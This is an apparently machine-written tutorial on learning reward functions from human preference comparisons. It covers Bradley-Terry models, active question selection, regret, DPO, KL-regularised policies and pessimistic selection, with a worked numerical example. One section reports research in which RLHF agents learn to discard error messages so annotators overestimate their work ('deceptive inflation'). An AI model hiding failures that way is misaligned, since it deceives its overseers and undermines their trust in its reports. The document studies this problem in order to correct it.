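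With feature differences d = (1, 1), the prediction depends on w·d = w₁ + w₂, which stays the same if w₁ rises by t and w₂ falls by t. For a pair with other differences, the same shift changes w·d by t(d₁ − d₂), so a comparison can reveal the shift only if the answers differ by unequal amounts in detail and accuracy. The most direct choice is a pair that trades one against the other, such as the detailed version against the accurate version, with d = (−1, 1). The 60–40 split from the running example gives w₂ − w₁ = 0.405. Combined with w₁ + w₂ = 3.178, this leaves only the weights in the last row.

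With m features, an engineer needs at least m pairs with linearly independent feature differences, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others. Some of these pairs can still give much more information than others. In the logistic model, the information one judgement gives about a shift in the weights is p(1 − p) times the square of the change in w·d that the shift causes, where p is the predicted share. For the difference w₂ − w₁, the pair of detailed and accurate versions gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24. Answers A and C differ by two units of each feature, and the predicted share preferring C is 69%, so this pair gives 0.69 × 0.31 × 4 = 0.85. One judgement of A against C therefore gives about as much information as three and a half judgements of the other pair, provided that people judge large trade-offs with no more noise than small ones.

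### Choosing the next question

With many features, it is hard to find good pairs by eye. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used driving as a test case. They had an algorithm construct pairs of trajectories that a car could follow, and asked a person to choose between them. They report that this approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not select or construct their questions.

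Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe the method, known as volume removal, in enough detail to follow:

1. The algorithm starts with a prior over the weights. Bıyık and Sadigh limit the length of the weight vector to 1, on the grounds that multiplying all weights by a positive number does not change which option a person prefers.
2. It draws 1,000 weight vectors from the current distribution. Each is a hypothesis about what the person values.
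3. For a candidate pair, it calculates how much probability each possible choice would remove from the distribution. This is the average, over the hypotheses, of 1 − P(choice | w).
4. It scores the pair by the smaller of these two amounts, so that a high-scoring question removes a lot whichever option the person picks. It then searches for the pair with the highest score.
5. The person chooses, the algorithm multiplies the distribution by the likelihood of that choice, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

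For example, suppose only the two extreme hypotheses from the last table remain, (ln 24, 0) and (0, ln 24), and they are equally likely.

| Pair | Share for first answer if only detail counts | Share for first answer if only accuracy counts | Volume removed, at least | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better in both ways against plain | 96% | 96% | 0.04 | 0 bits |
| Detailed against accurate | 96% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.76 bits |
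| Two identical answers | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal correctly ranks the trade-off above the pair in which one answer is better in both ways. But it gives a pair of identical answers the same score as the trade-off, even though comparing them provides no information. Choosing either identical answer removes half of the volume, but equally from both hypotheses, so their relative probability doesn't change.

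Information gain, in the last column, fixes this. It is the algorithm's uncertainty about the person's choice, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For identical answers, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the trade-off, they are 1 bit and 0.24 bits, so the gain is 0.76 bits. The subtraction also favours questions that a person with definite values would find easy to answer. In simulations on four tasks, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that the algorithm learned the weights significantly faster with information gain than with volume removal.

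Volume removal does have a theoretical guarantee. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that the problem is submodular, meaning that questions bring diminishing returns. Picking the best next question each time is therefore nearly as good as planning the whole series. To remove 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy, the algorithm needs at most about three times as many questions. But identical answers also remove volume, so the guarantee does not ensure accurate weights.

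Searching for each question can be slow. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulator, it took 79.2 seconds per question. When the algorithm chose ten questions at once, the average fell to about 5.5 seconds. On four other simulated tasks, it fell from 96–189 seconds to about 4. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that part of this gain came from the batch methods picking from 500,000 pairs sampled in advance, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space.

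Questions in a batch can also be redundant, because the ten highest-scoring pairs may be almost the same question. Bıyık and Sadigh's most successful method starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs and repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two most similar pairs until ten are left. On a simple simulated task, it needed fewer questions than taking the top ten, but more than choosing one at a time. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) uses a probability distribution over whole batches that favours informative and dissimilar questions.

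Ten people then answered 150 questions chosen by the batch method, about driving and about throwing a ball. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving, and about 100 gave reasonable results for the ball. Each task had only four hand-chosen features. No one answered random questions for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many questions the batch method saved people. The fitted weights did capture one participant's unusual preference for collisions over leaving the road.

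Active selection is riskier when no Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences, because the fitted weights then depend on the mix of comparisons the algorithm chooses. It tends to choose pairs for which its current hypotheses predict different preferences, so the final weights may fit those pairs well and others badly.

### Ties, rankings and strength of preference

A plain comparison forces people to choose even when both options seem equally good. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* also tested an "About Equal" button, which greatly improved volume removal, although information gain still learned faster. The problem of identical answers suggests why volume removal improved. A common model of ties subtracts a threshold from each option's reward advantage before applying the logistic curve, then assigns the remaining probability to a tie. With a threshold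 of 1.5, people call identical answers equal 64% of the time. That response removes only 0.36 of the volume, while the question about trading detail against accuracy removes at least 0.57, so the useless question now scores lower than the useful one. Knox and colleagues used a simpler approach, counting a tie as half a choice for each option.

People can also rank several answers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* covers rankings, choices of the best among many options, and scaled comparisons, where people also say how much better one option is. Under Luce's choice axiom, a person builds a ranking by picking the best answer and then the best of those remaining. The plain, detailed and accurate versions have strengths of 1, 4 and 6, so the ranking accurate, detailed, plain has probability 6/11 × 4/5 = 44%. Splitting the ranking into three pairs and multiplying their probabilities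 as if they were independent gives 41%. This also overstates the precision of the data, because the person made two choices and the analyst counts three. Still, a ranking of three answers can carry up to 2.6 bits of information, while a single comparison without ties carries at most 1.

The way a group splits on a pair shows how strong the preference is, but there is no split when only one person judges each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time instead, since people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. Some earlier methods use a drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. Others assume that response time and preference strength are related in the same way for everyone.

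*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that faster responses indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar judgements, such as those by one annotator. Suppose one annotator takes 3 seconds on one pair and 9 on another, and a second annotator takes 20 and 40. The method infers that each had a stronger preference on their faster pair. It does not infer that the first annotator's 9-second preference was stronger than the second's 20-second one, because the second may just read slowly. Ranking preferences by strength still doesn't determine the scale of the reward, and a quick answer can also come from inattention. *ResponseRank* notes that measuring how well a model has learned preference strength remains hard.

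### Choices based on regret

The calculations above assume that people choose the behaviour with more reward. For behaviour that unfolds over time, most methods measure this by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip that people see. Knox and colleagues think people pay more attention to whether the agent made good decisions. For example, an agent might receive a reward of −1 for each step on the way to a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, although most viewers would prefer the first.

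Knox and colleagues propose to model choices with regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the value function of the best possible policy. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If the logistic function applies to the difference in regret, 98% of people should prefer the first clip. When results are partly random, the definition compares expected outcomes, so a lucky bet on a bad lottery still counts as a bad decision.

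Regret has a theoretical advantage over partial return. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret identify the best policies, even if people choose without error. Choices based on partial return may not, as their gamble and the agent that never reaches its goal show.

To test whether partial return or regret better describes people's preferences, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Participants saw these rewards as dollars, then chose between pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They used the true rewards to predict these choices under each model and measured the average log loss, which is lower for better predictions.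 The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

The learned rewards showed a similar pattern. Both models led to near-optimal policies with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret model did so more often with about 20 to 90. The researchers had collected some of the pairs only to help the partial return model, which did worse than an agent moving at random when those pairs were left out.

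This is good evidence against partial return in this game, but participants had studied the rewards and could see the whole map. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which they often can't in unfamiliar tasks. It is also harder to fit, because V* changes with the candidate reward and the researchers had to approximate V*.

The two models of human preference are equivalent for a language model that gives one complete answer to a prompt. Knox and colleagues note that they coincide when both clips start in the same state, have predictable results and end the episode, and two answers to one prompt meet these conditions. The two models differ when people compare replies in the middle of a conversation. If people choose a clarifying question because of the better answer it leads to, their choices reflect the question's advantage, which is the negative of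 its regret.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if engineers use a learned advantage as an ordinary reward. An exact advantage is zero for the best reply and negative for the rest, so a model that always picks the highest-scoring reply does well without planning ahead. Maximising the sum of exact advantages over a conversation also favours the best replies. But comparisons depend only on the differences between scores, so the learned scores may all be off by the same constant. If every score is 1 too high, the best reply earns 1 instead of 0, and a model that maximises the total gains by prolonging the conversation. Developers who train on whole conversations therefore need to know whether annotators judged a reply by itself or by where it would lead.

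### Annotators who see only part of what happened

People may also judge correctly by their own values but lack the relevant facts. Suppose annotators have weights of ln 4 for detail and ln 6 for accuracy, but cannot check accuracy and assume that every answer has one unit of it. Answer A, which is long and wrong, then seems better than C by two units of detail. The odds in its favour are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so 94% choose it. If they could check the facts, 69% would choose C. A reward model fitted to the uninformed choices gives accuracy no weight, and adding annotators who also cannot check accuracy would only make the fit more precise.

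*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for agents that do some of their work out of the annotator's sight. In its model, an annotator sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses by the expected reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF then trains the agent to behave in ways that look good to the annotator. In one example, an agent installs software while the annotator reads the log. If an installation fails, the agent can discard the error messages. An annotator who sees no message may think that the agent never tried the installation, which seems better than a failure. If the annotator is trusting enough, the agent learns to hide its errors.

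Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes people overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, and so earns a higher score. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real reward to avoid being underestimated. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a suspicious annotator assumes the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long log, though the annotator would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues proved that if each course of events always produces the same observation, any policy ordinary RLHF learns that is not truly optimal must show at least one of these failures. The result also covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

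An engineer who knew what annotators believed could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward function. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated annotator. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can't recover differences in reward that never affect what annotators expect. In the running example, annotators assign the same accuracy to every answer, so they would make the same choices whether accuracy had a weight of 0 or 100. Knowing their beliefs doesn't help determine the weight, so someone has to check the facts.

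When annotators' beliefs leave enough information to infer the reward, small errors in how the engineer models those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But the method needs a probability for every possible course of events given every observation, and in complex settings people don't hold beliefs that detailed. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what annotators expect about the features that matter for the reward. They also mention alternatives, such as combining many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones by people who see everything.

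### Separating values from irrationality

Regret and mistaken beliefs are two accounts of how people get from values to choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of data on behaviour alone is enough to learn the right account together with the values. The paper treats a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

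The choices in the running example fit several combinations of values and ways of choosing. People may weight the two features by (1.386, 1.792) and tend to choose the answer they value more, or weight them by (−1.386, −1.792) and tend to choose the answer they value less. They may also value neither feature and choose in these proportions out of habit. All three explanations predict the same shares for every pair of answers, so new comparisons cannot distinguish them. The Bradley-Terry model excludes the last two by assuming that people tend to choose the answer they value more.

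When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also generate it, so describing them cannot take much less code than describing the behaviour. The habit account consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero, so it adds only a few lines to that minimum. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds very little code, so the absurd accounts are among the simplest.

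Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is more complex because it has to specify people's biases. For example, experimenters have found that thinking of the last digits of their social security number affects how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human values has to specify how much of each price is bias. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The mathematical part also depends on the programming language, since the sensible account could have the shortest program in a contrived language. They restrict it to "reasonable" languages, a term without an agreed definition.

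One reply is that people judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope a few will be enough to infer the rest from data. One approach they find promising is to start with a planner that is rational apart from random noise, and adjust it to fit systematic mistakes. They are more sceptical of explaining biases as an efficient use of limited thinking capacity in the environment where humans evolved. This is very difficult in practice, and it assumes that people want roughly what natural selection favoured.

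The argument also applies to preference comparisons, even though people state directly which answer is better. A statement is also behaviour, and an engineer still has to decide how far it reflects the speaker's values. Extreme alternatives, such as people who consistently choose what they dislike, are easy to dismiss, but milder ones are harder to rule out. Suppose half of the fitted weight on detail comes from a tendency to mistake length for effort. The true weight on detail is then 0.693, and a unit of accuracy is worth 2.59 units of detail instead of 1.29. Both accounts fit the choices perfectly. An engineer could give annotators more time and see whether they choose detail less often, but treating the slower choices as correct is itself a normative assumption.

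## Using the learned weights to choose actions

Suppose an engineer accepts the fitted weights of ln 4 for detail and ln 6 for accuracy. Candidate answers A, B and C then have rewards of ln 16 = 2.77, ln 24 = 3.18 and ln 36 = 3.58. The engineer still needs a selection rule to turn these rewards into a policy, and different rules produce very different policies.

### The highest score

The simplest rule is to always pick the answer with the highest reward. Mathematicians write this as argmax, and reinforcement-learning researchers call the resulting policy greedy. In the example, this means choosing C every time.

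If the reward function is right, no policy has a higher expected reward than always choosing C, because mixing in any other action lowers the average. This rule uses only the order of the rewards, so its choice does not depend on their scale or on an added constant, neither of which the comparisons determine.

But the rule also doesn't account for how close the rewards are. C leads B by 0.405, which means a 60–40 split in predicted preferences, but the policy would be the same if the lead were 0.001. A small error can therefore change the policy completely. If the weight on detail rose just above the weight on accuracy, the policy would switch from C to A.

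A greedy policy also gives all the probability to the top answer, however many people would have preferred another. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe this as preference collapse in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. In the example, the fitted model predicts that 31% of people prefer A to C, but the policy would never give them A.

### Softmax

The softmax rule gives every answer some probability, and more to those with higher rewards:

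P(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all available answers. The three rewards exponentiate to 16, 24 and 36, which add up to 76, so the model gives A 21% of the time, B 32% and C 47%.

The softmax rule is Luce's choice model for more than two options. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same formula for the probability that a person ranks an option first. A softmax agent therefore gives C as often as people would pick it as the best of the three. This is reasonable if people choose differently because their tastes differ. If some of them chose carelessly, the agent reproduces their mistakes.

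Unlike argmax, softmax depends on the scale of the weights. Halving both weights gives 27%, 33% and 40%, and doubling them gives 12%, 27% and 61%. Careless annotators therefore make the agent more random, because they produce smaller fitted weights. An engineer can compensate by dividing all rewards by a number called the temperature. A low temperature brings the policy close to argmax, and a high one makes all answers almost equally likely.

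Softmax probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so a small error in the fit has a small effect. Softmax also produces every answer occasionally, so people can compare the answers and correct the weights.

A softmax can choose bad answers most of the time if there are enough of them. Suppose the agent could also give any of 1,000 useless answers with no detail and no accuracy. Each has a reward of 0, which exponentiates to 1, so their weights total 1,000, compared with 76 for the three original answers. The agent then gives a useless answer 93% of the time. A language model can produce far more bad texts than good ones, so a softmax over all possible texts could give mostly nonsense.

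### Sequences of actions

An agent that acts several times in a row has to compare whole policies, since an action with little reward of its own can lead to something better. A linear reward makes this easier. If the agent is in situation xₜ at step t and takes action yₜ, the expected total reward of policy π is

E[Σₜ w·φ(xₜ, yₜ)] = w · E[Σₜ φ(xₜ, yₜ)] = w · μ(π).

The weights are the same at every step, so we can move them outside the sum and the expectation. This leaves μ(π), a list of expected feature totals, which are the amounts of detail, accuracy and so on that the policy produces on average over a whole run.

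For example, suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. The model can give C at once, which is worth 3.58, or ask for clarification, which has no detail or accuracy itself. If the user replies, the model can give an answer with one unit of detail and two of accuracy; if the user leaves, the reward is zero. If 80% of users reply, the expected totals are 0.8 for detail and 1.6 for accuracy, so asking is worth 0.8 × 1.386 + 1.6 × 1.792 = 3.98. This is better than answering at once, though a model that maximized only the next step's reward would never ask. If fewer than 72% of users replied, giving C immediately would be better.

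The engineer can estimate μ(π) once, by running the policy many times and averaging the totals. If new comparisons change the weights, the engineer can multiply each average by its new weight and add the results to get the policy's new value, without running it again. Two policies with the same average totals have the same value under any weights. Abbeel and Ng used this to learn from an expert, because an agent that matches the expert's average totals does as well as the expert under the expert's own weights, even if nobody knows exactly what those weights are.

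The formula also simplifies decisions under uncertainty. Given a posterior distribution over the weights, a policy's average worth is the average weights times μ(π). An agent that maximises this average therefore needs only the average weights, and the spread of the posterior doesn't affect its choice.

This method works only if the reward for a run is linear in the feature totals. If a second clarifying question annoys the user more than the first, for example, the engineer would have to add a feature for repeated questions.

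### Staying close to a reference policy

Language-model developers want to improve on the reference policy, π_ref, without losing its ability to write sensible text. The KL-regularised rule looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over all answers to the prompt. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often gives answers that the reference rarely gives.

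Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out a derivation of the best policy, which earlier work in reinforcement learning had already found. For a single prompt, it takes four steps:

1. Write the objective as one sum over answers, Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].
2. Define a candidate policy π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
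3. Put this expression for r(y) into the sum. The reference probabilities cancel, and the objective becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore largest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only if π = π*.

The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference probability as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

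Suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. With β = 1, the products are 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 and 0.1 × 36 = 3.6. Dividing each by their sum, 20.4, gives the second row of this table:

| KL penalty strength | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.98 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 47% | 35% | 18% | 3.06 | 0.04 |
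| β = 0.5 | 34% | 38% | 28% | 3.16 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.25 | 13% | 32% | 55% | 3.35 | 0.76 |
| β close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.58 | 2.30 |

The policy hardly differs from the reference when β is large, and almost always gives the highest-reward answer when β is near zero. In between, an answer's probability depends on both its reward and how often the reference gives it. C has the highest reward, but the reference gives A six times as often as C, so C becomes more likely than A only when β falls below about 0.45.

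Softmax is the special case in which β is 1 and the reference model gives all answers equal probability. A better reference model solves the problem of the 1,000 useless answers. If it gives a useless answer only 1% of the time, and otherwise chooses among A, B and C as before, the policy with β = 1 does so 0.05% of the time.

The reference also limits which answers the new policy can learn to give. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, so does the new policy, however high the answer's reward. If one answer is 100,000 times less likely than another under the reference, its reward must be 11.5β higher for the two to become equally likely. A reward can therefore make rare good behaviour common, but it can't easily produce behaviour that is almost absent from the reference.

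Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Halving the weights and setting β = 0.25 gives the same policy as the original weights with β = 0.5. More careless annotators lead to smaller fitted rewards, so a developer who switches to them and keeps the same β will get a policy closer to the reference. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies Z and all the products by the same factor.

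Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing to a few high-scoring answers. A small β weakens both effects, which can do harm if the reward is wrong. Other measures of distance from the reference are possible. Raheja and Pochhi note that they differ in how much they let the policy concentrate on one type of answer.

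With three answers, the formula gives the exact policy. For a real language model, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute directly. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning to move the model towards the optimal policy.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling avoids this training. The reference model writes n answers to the prompt, the reward function scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

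With n = 4, the user sees A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 13%. The user sees C if at least one sample is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%, and sees B the remaining 53% of the time. C becomes more likely as n grows, reaching 81% at n = 16. The rule approaches argmax over the answers that the reference can give.

Like argmax, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect it. The number of samples controls how strongly it favors high-reward answers, as β does. But in the example, best-of-4 chooses B 53% of the time, while no value of β gives B more than 38%. Best-of-4 chooses B whenever B is among the four samples and C isn't, even though B's reward is only slightly higher than A's.

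Despite its simplicity, best-of-n loses little reward here. Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 3.26 and a KL divergence from the reference of 0.52. A KL-regularised policy with the same divergence (β of about 0.31) has an expected reward of 3.28, which is by definition the highest possible at that divergence.

Best-of-n also lets an engineer change the weights without retraining the model. But each reply takes more computation, because the model has to write n answers and the reward function has to score them. Rafailov and colleagues found it a strong baseline but thought it impractical even for moderate n. In their dialogue experiment, the quality of the chosen answers stopped improving at around 128 samples.

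### Direct preference optimisation

Step 2 of the derivation expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues used this to train the policy directly on comparisons, a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). When people compare two answers to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. If y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, the probability of choosing y₁ is

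σ(β ln(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β ln(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

This formula contains no reward function and no sum over all texts. DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It still fits a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, but it now fits the language model's answer probabilities.

In the running example, the difference between two answers' rewards can be recovered from the best policy. At β = 0.5, this policy gives C 2.84 times as often as the reference does, and A 0.56 times as often. The ratio of these numbers is 5.06, and half its logarithm is 0.81, which is the difference between the rewards of C and A. The formula therefore predicts that 69% of people prefer C to A, as the fitted weights do. With enough comparisons among the three answers, DPO would reach the policy of 34%, 38% and 28%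 without anyone measuring detail or accuracy.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model predicts the opposite choice, as in the logistic regression for value weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate if they removed this scaling.

DPO drops the separate reward model, the reinforcement-learning stage and the need to generate new answers during training, but it keeps several assumptions of the longer procedure. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, which explains them with one number per answer. The reference model must give every answer a probability above zero, and the language model being trained must be flexible enough to represent the best policy. The change of formula doesn't restrict which rewards DPO can learn, because Rafailov and colleagues proved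 that for every reward function, some policy produces the same rewards apart from a constant added for each prompt.

DPO makes the learned values harder to read. With a linear reward function, the engineer can see from the weights that a unit of accuracy is worth 1.29 units of detail. DPO produces only a language model, so the engineer would have to compare its answer probabilities with the reference model's to work out the implied reward.

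The first experiments favoured DPO. In one, language models had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure success exactly. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence they measured, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so DPO got closer to it in practice.

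With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's in 58% of pairs. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, but the experiment had no strong PPO system for comparison because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned base model. The largest model in these experiments had only 6 billion parameters.

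Raheja and Pochhi report that PPO has since done better than DPO when the preference data lack diversity. The running example suggests why. Suppose people compare only A and B, and 60% choose B. At β = 0.5, the DPO formula fits this split whenever the policy gives B 1.125 times as often as A. The best policy, which gives A 34% of the time, B 38% and C 28%, meets this condition. So does a policy that gives A 4% of the time, B 4.5% and C 91.5%, although it is far from the reference and nobody has judged C. DPO has no separate penalty for that distance. Raheja and Pochhi explain that its KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not limit the model before it gets there.

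For the same reason, methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons need data on every kind of answer the policy might give. Methods that generate new answers during training need data only on what the best policy would do, according to a theorem by Song and colleagues described in the survey. Song and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and measures that penalty on newly generated answers.

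If everyone prefers C to A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the odds of C against A grow, and a larger β doesn't stop this. A separate reward model has the same problem, but an engineer can regularise it before using it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes the loss to give the difference in implied reward a target of 1. With β = 0.5 and a unanimous vote, the odds of C against A then stop rising once they have grown by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4.

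Liu and colleagues favour a separate reward model when comparisons are scarce or the preference model may be wrong, and DPO when the language model can represent people's preferences well.

### Acting on uncertain weights

All these rules treat the fitted reward as if it were known. Zhu and colleagues show that a greedy policy can perform badly as a result, even when the true reward is linear and people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

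The example has four actions and two features that matter. The true weights are −1 and 0.1, so action 4 is best. In a dataset of n comparisons, n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2, and only one is between actions 2 and 3. Comparisons between actions 1 and 2 depend only on the second weight, so a large dataset gives a very precise estimate of that weight. All the information about the first weight comes from the single comparison between actions 2 and 3.

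In that comparison, action 3 is better by 1, but a person still picks action 2 with probability 27%. If this happens, the fitted first weight is positive, and it rises as far as the limit that Zhu and colleagues place on the size of the weights. The table shows the result for 10,000 comparisons, assuming that the estimate of the second weight comes out at its true value:

| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Lowest plausible reward |
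|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The greedy policy picks action 1, which is 1.0 worse than action 4. Adding more comparisons between actions 1 and 2 doesn't correct the mistake about the first weight, so the average loss is at least 0.27 however large the dataset is. Zhu and colleagues prove a looser bound of 0.1.

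The fit nevertheless looks excellent by the usual measure, the error in predicted reward differences averaged over the pairs in the data. They prove that this error shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features. In the example, the one pair with a large error hardly affects an average over 10,000 comparisons. But a greedy policy picks the action with the highest fitted reward, and that reward can easily be the highest because the fit overestimates it. Accuracy on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem either if they came from the same mix of pairs.

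Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic rule:

1. Fit the weights as usual.
2. Collect all the weights that remain plausible given the data. This set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well, and wide in directions they cover badly.
3. For each policy, find its lowest worth under any weights in the set.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest worth is highest.

For a linear reward, steps 2 and 3 reduce to one formula. The pessimistic value of a policy is its fitted value minus a penalty, which is larger when the comparisons provide less information about the policy's average features.

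The last column of the table shows how this works. A single choice rules out very little, so the first weight could be anywhere between about −1.5 and 1.4. The rewards of actions 1 and 2 both depend on that weight, so their lowest plausible values are far below zero. Action 4's reward depends only on the second weight, which has a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.14, so the rule correctly chooses action 4. Although nobody had compared action 4 with anything, it differs from action 3 in exactly the way action 1 differs from action 2, so the data cover it well.

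Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, the rule has to measure every reward relative to a baseline, which is action 3 in the table. The choice of baseline doesn't affect a greedy policy, but it can change the size of the pessimistic penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the baseline.

They prove that in this example the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, its loss fell towards zero, while the greedy policy did not improve even though its fitted weights became more accurate by the usual measure. More generally, the guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best policy. If the comparisons provide no information about the features of the best answer, the pessimistic rule will avoid that answer. Pessimism also protects only against having too few comparisons, so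 it doesn't help when annotators can't check accuracy.

The uncertainty measure used in the penalty can also help choose new pairs for annotators to compare. The deployed policy can then avoid actions whose features the data cover poorly, while annotators judge pairs that differ in those features.

Zhu and colleagues assume fixed, known features, and note that their algorithm may not work directly with a neural network. They see the usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical substitute, because it keeps the model near the data. This is a good argument if the compared answers came from the reference policy, since the answers it often gives are then also the ones people have judged. If the compared answers came from other models, the KL penalty would still favour the reference policy's common answers, including any that no annotator had seen.

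## Replacing hand-chosen features with a neural reward model

So far, an engineer has had to list the reward function's features. A neural network can learn its own. It takes in raw behaviour, such as video frames or text, and outputs a single reward, and training on comparisons adjusts the network's weights. For example, the network could learn a feature that multiplies detail by accuracy. If that feature has a weight of 1, answer B's reward rises from 3.18 to 4.18, while A stays at 2.77 and C at 3.58, so B now has the highest reward.

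### Clips of robots and video games

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* applied this idea to simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted non-experts to be able to teach an agent behaviour they could recognise but not demonstrate. Earlier systems had mostly used hand-coded features and handled much simpler tasks.

One network holds the policy and another predicts reward. Three processes run at the same time, without waiting for each other:

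1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from these runs and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equally good or says that they can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward predictor to all the choices collected so far.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. The predictor assigned a reward to every step, and the researchers modelled people's choices using partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip. Knox and colleagues later criticised this approach. A tie counted as half a choice for each clip, and the program discarded pairs the person could not compare.

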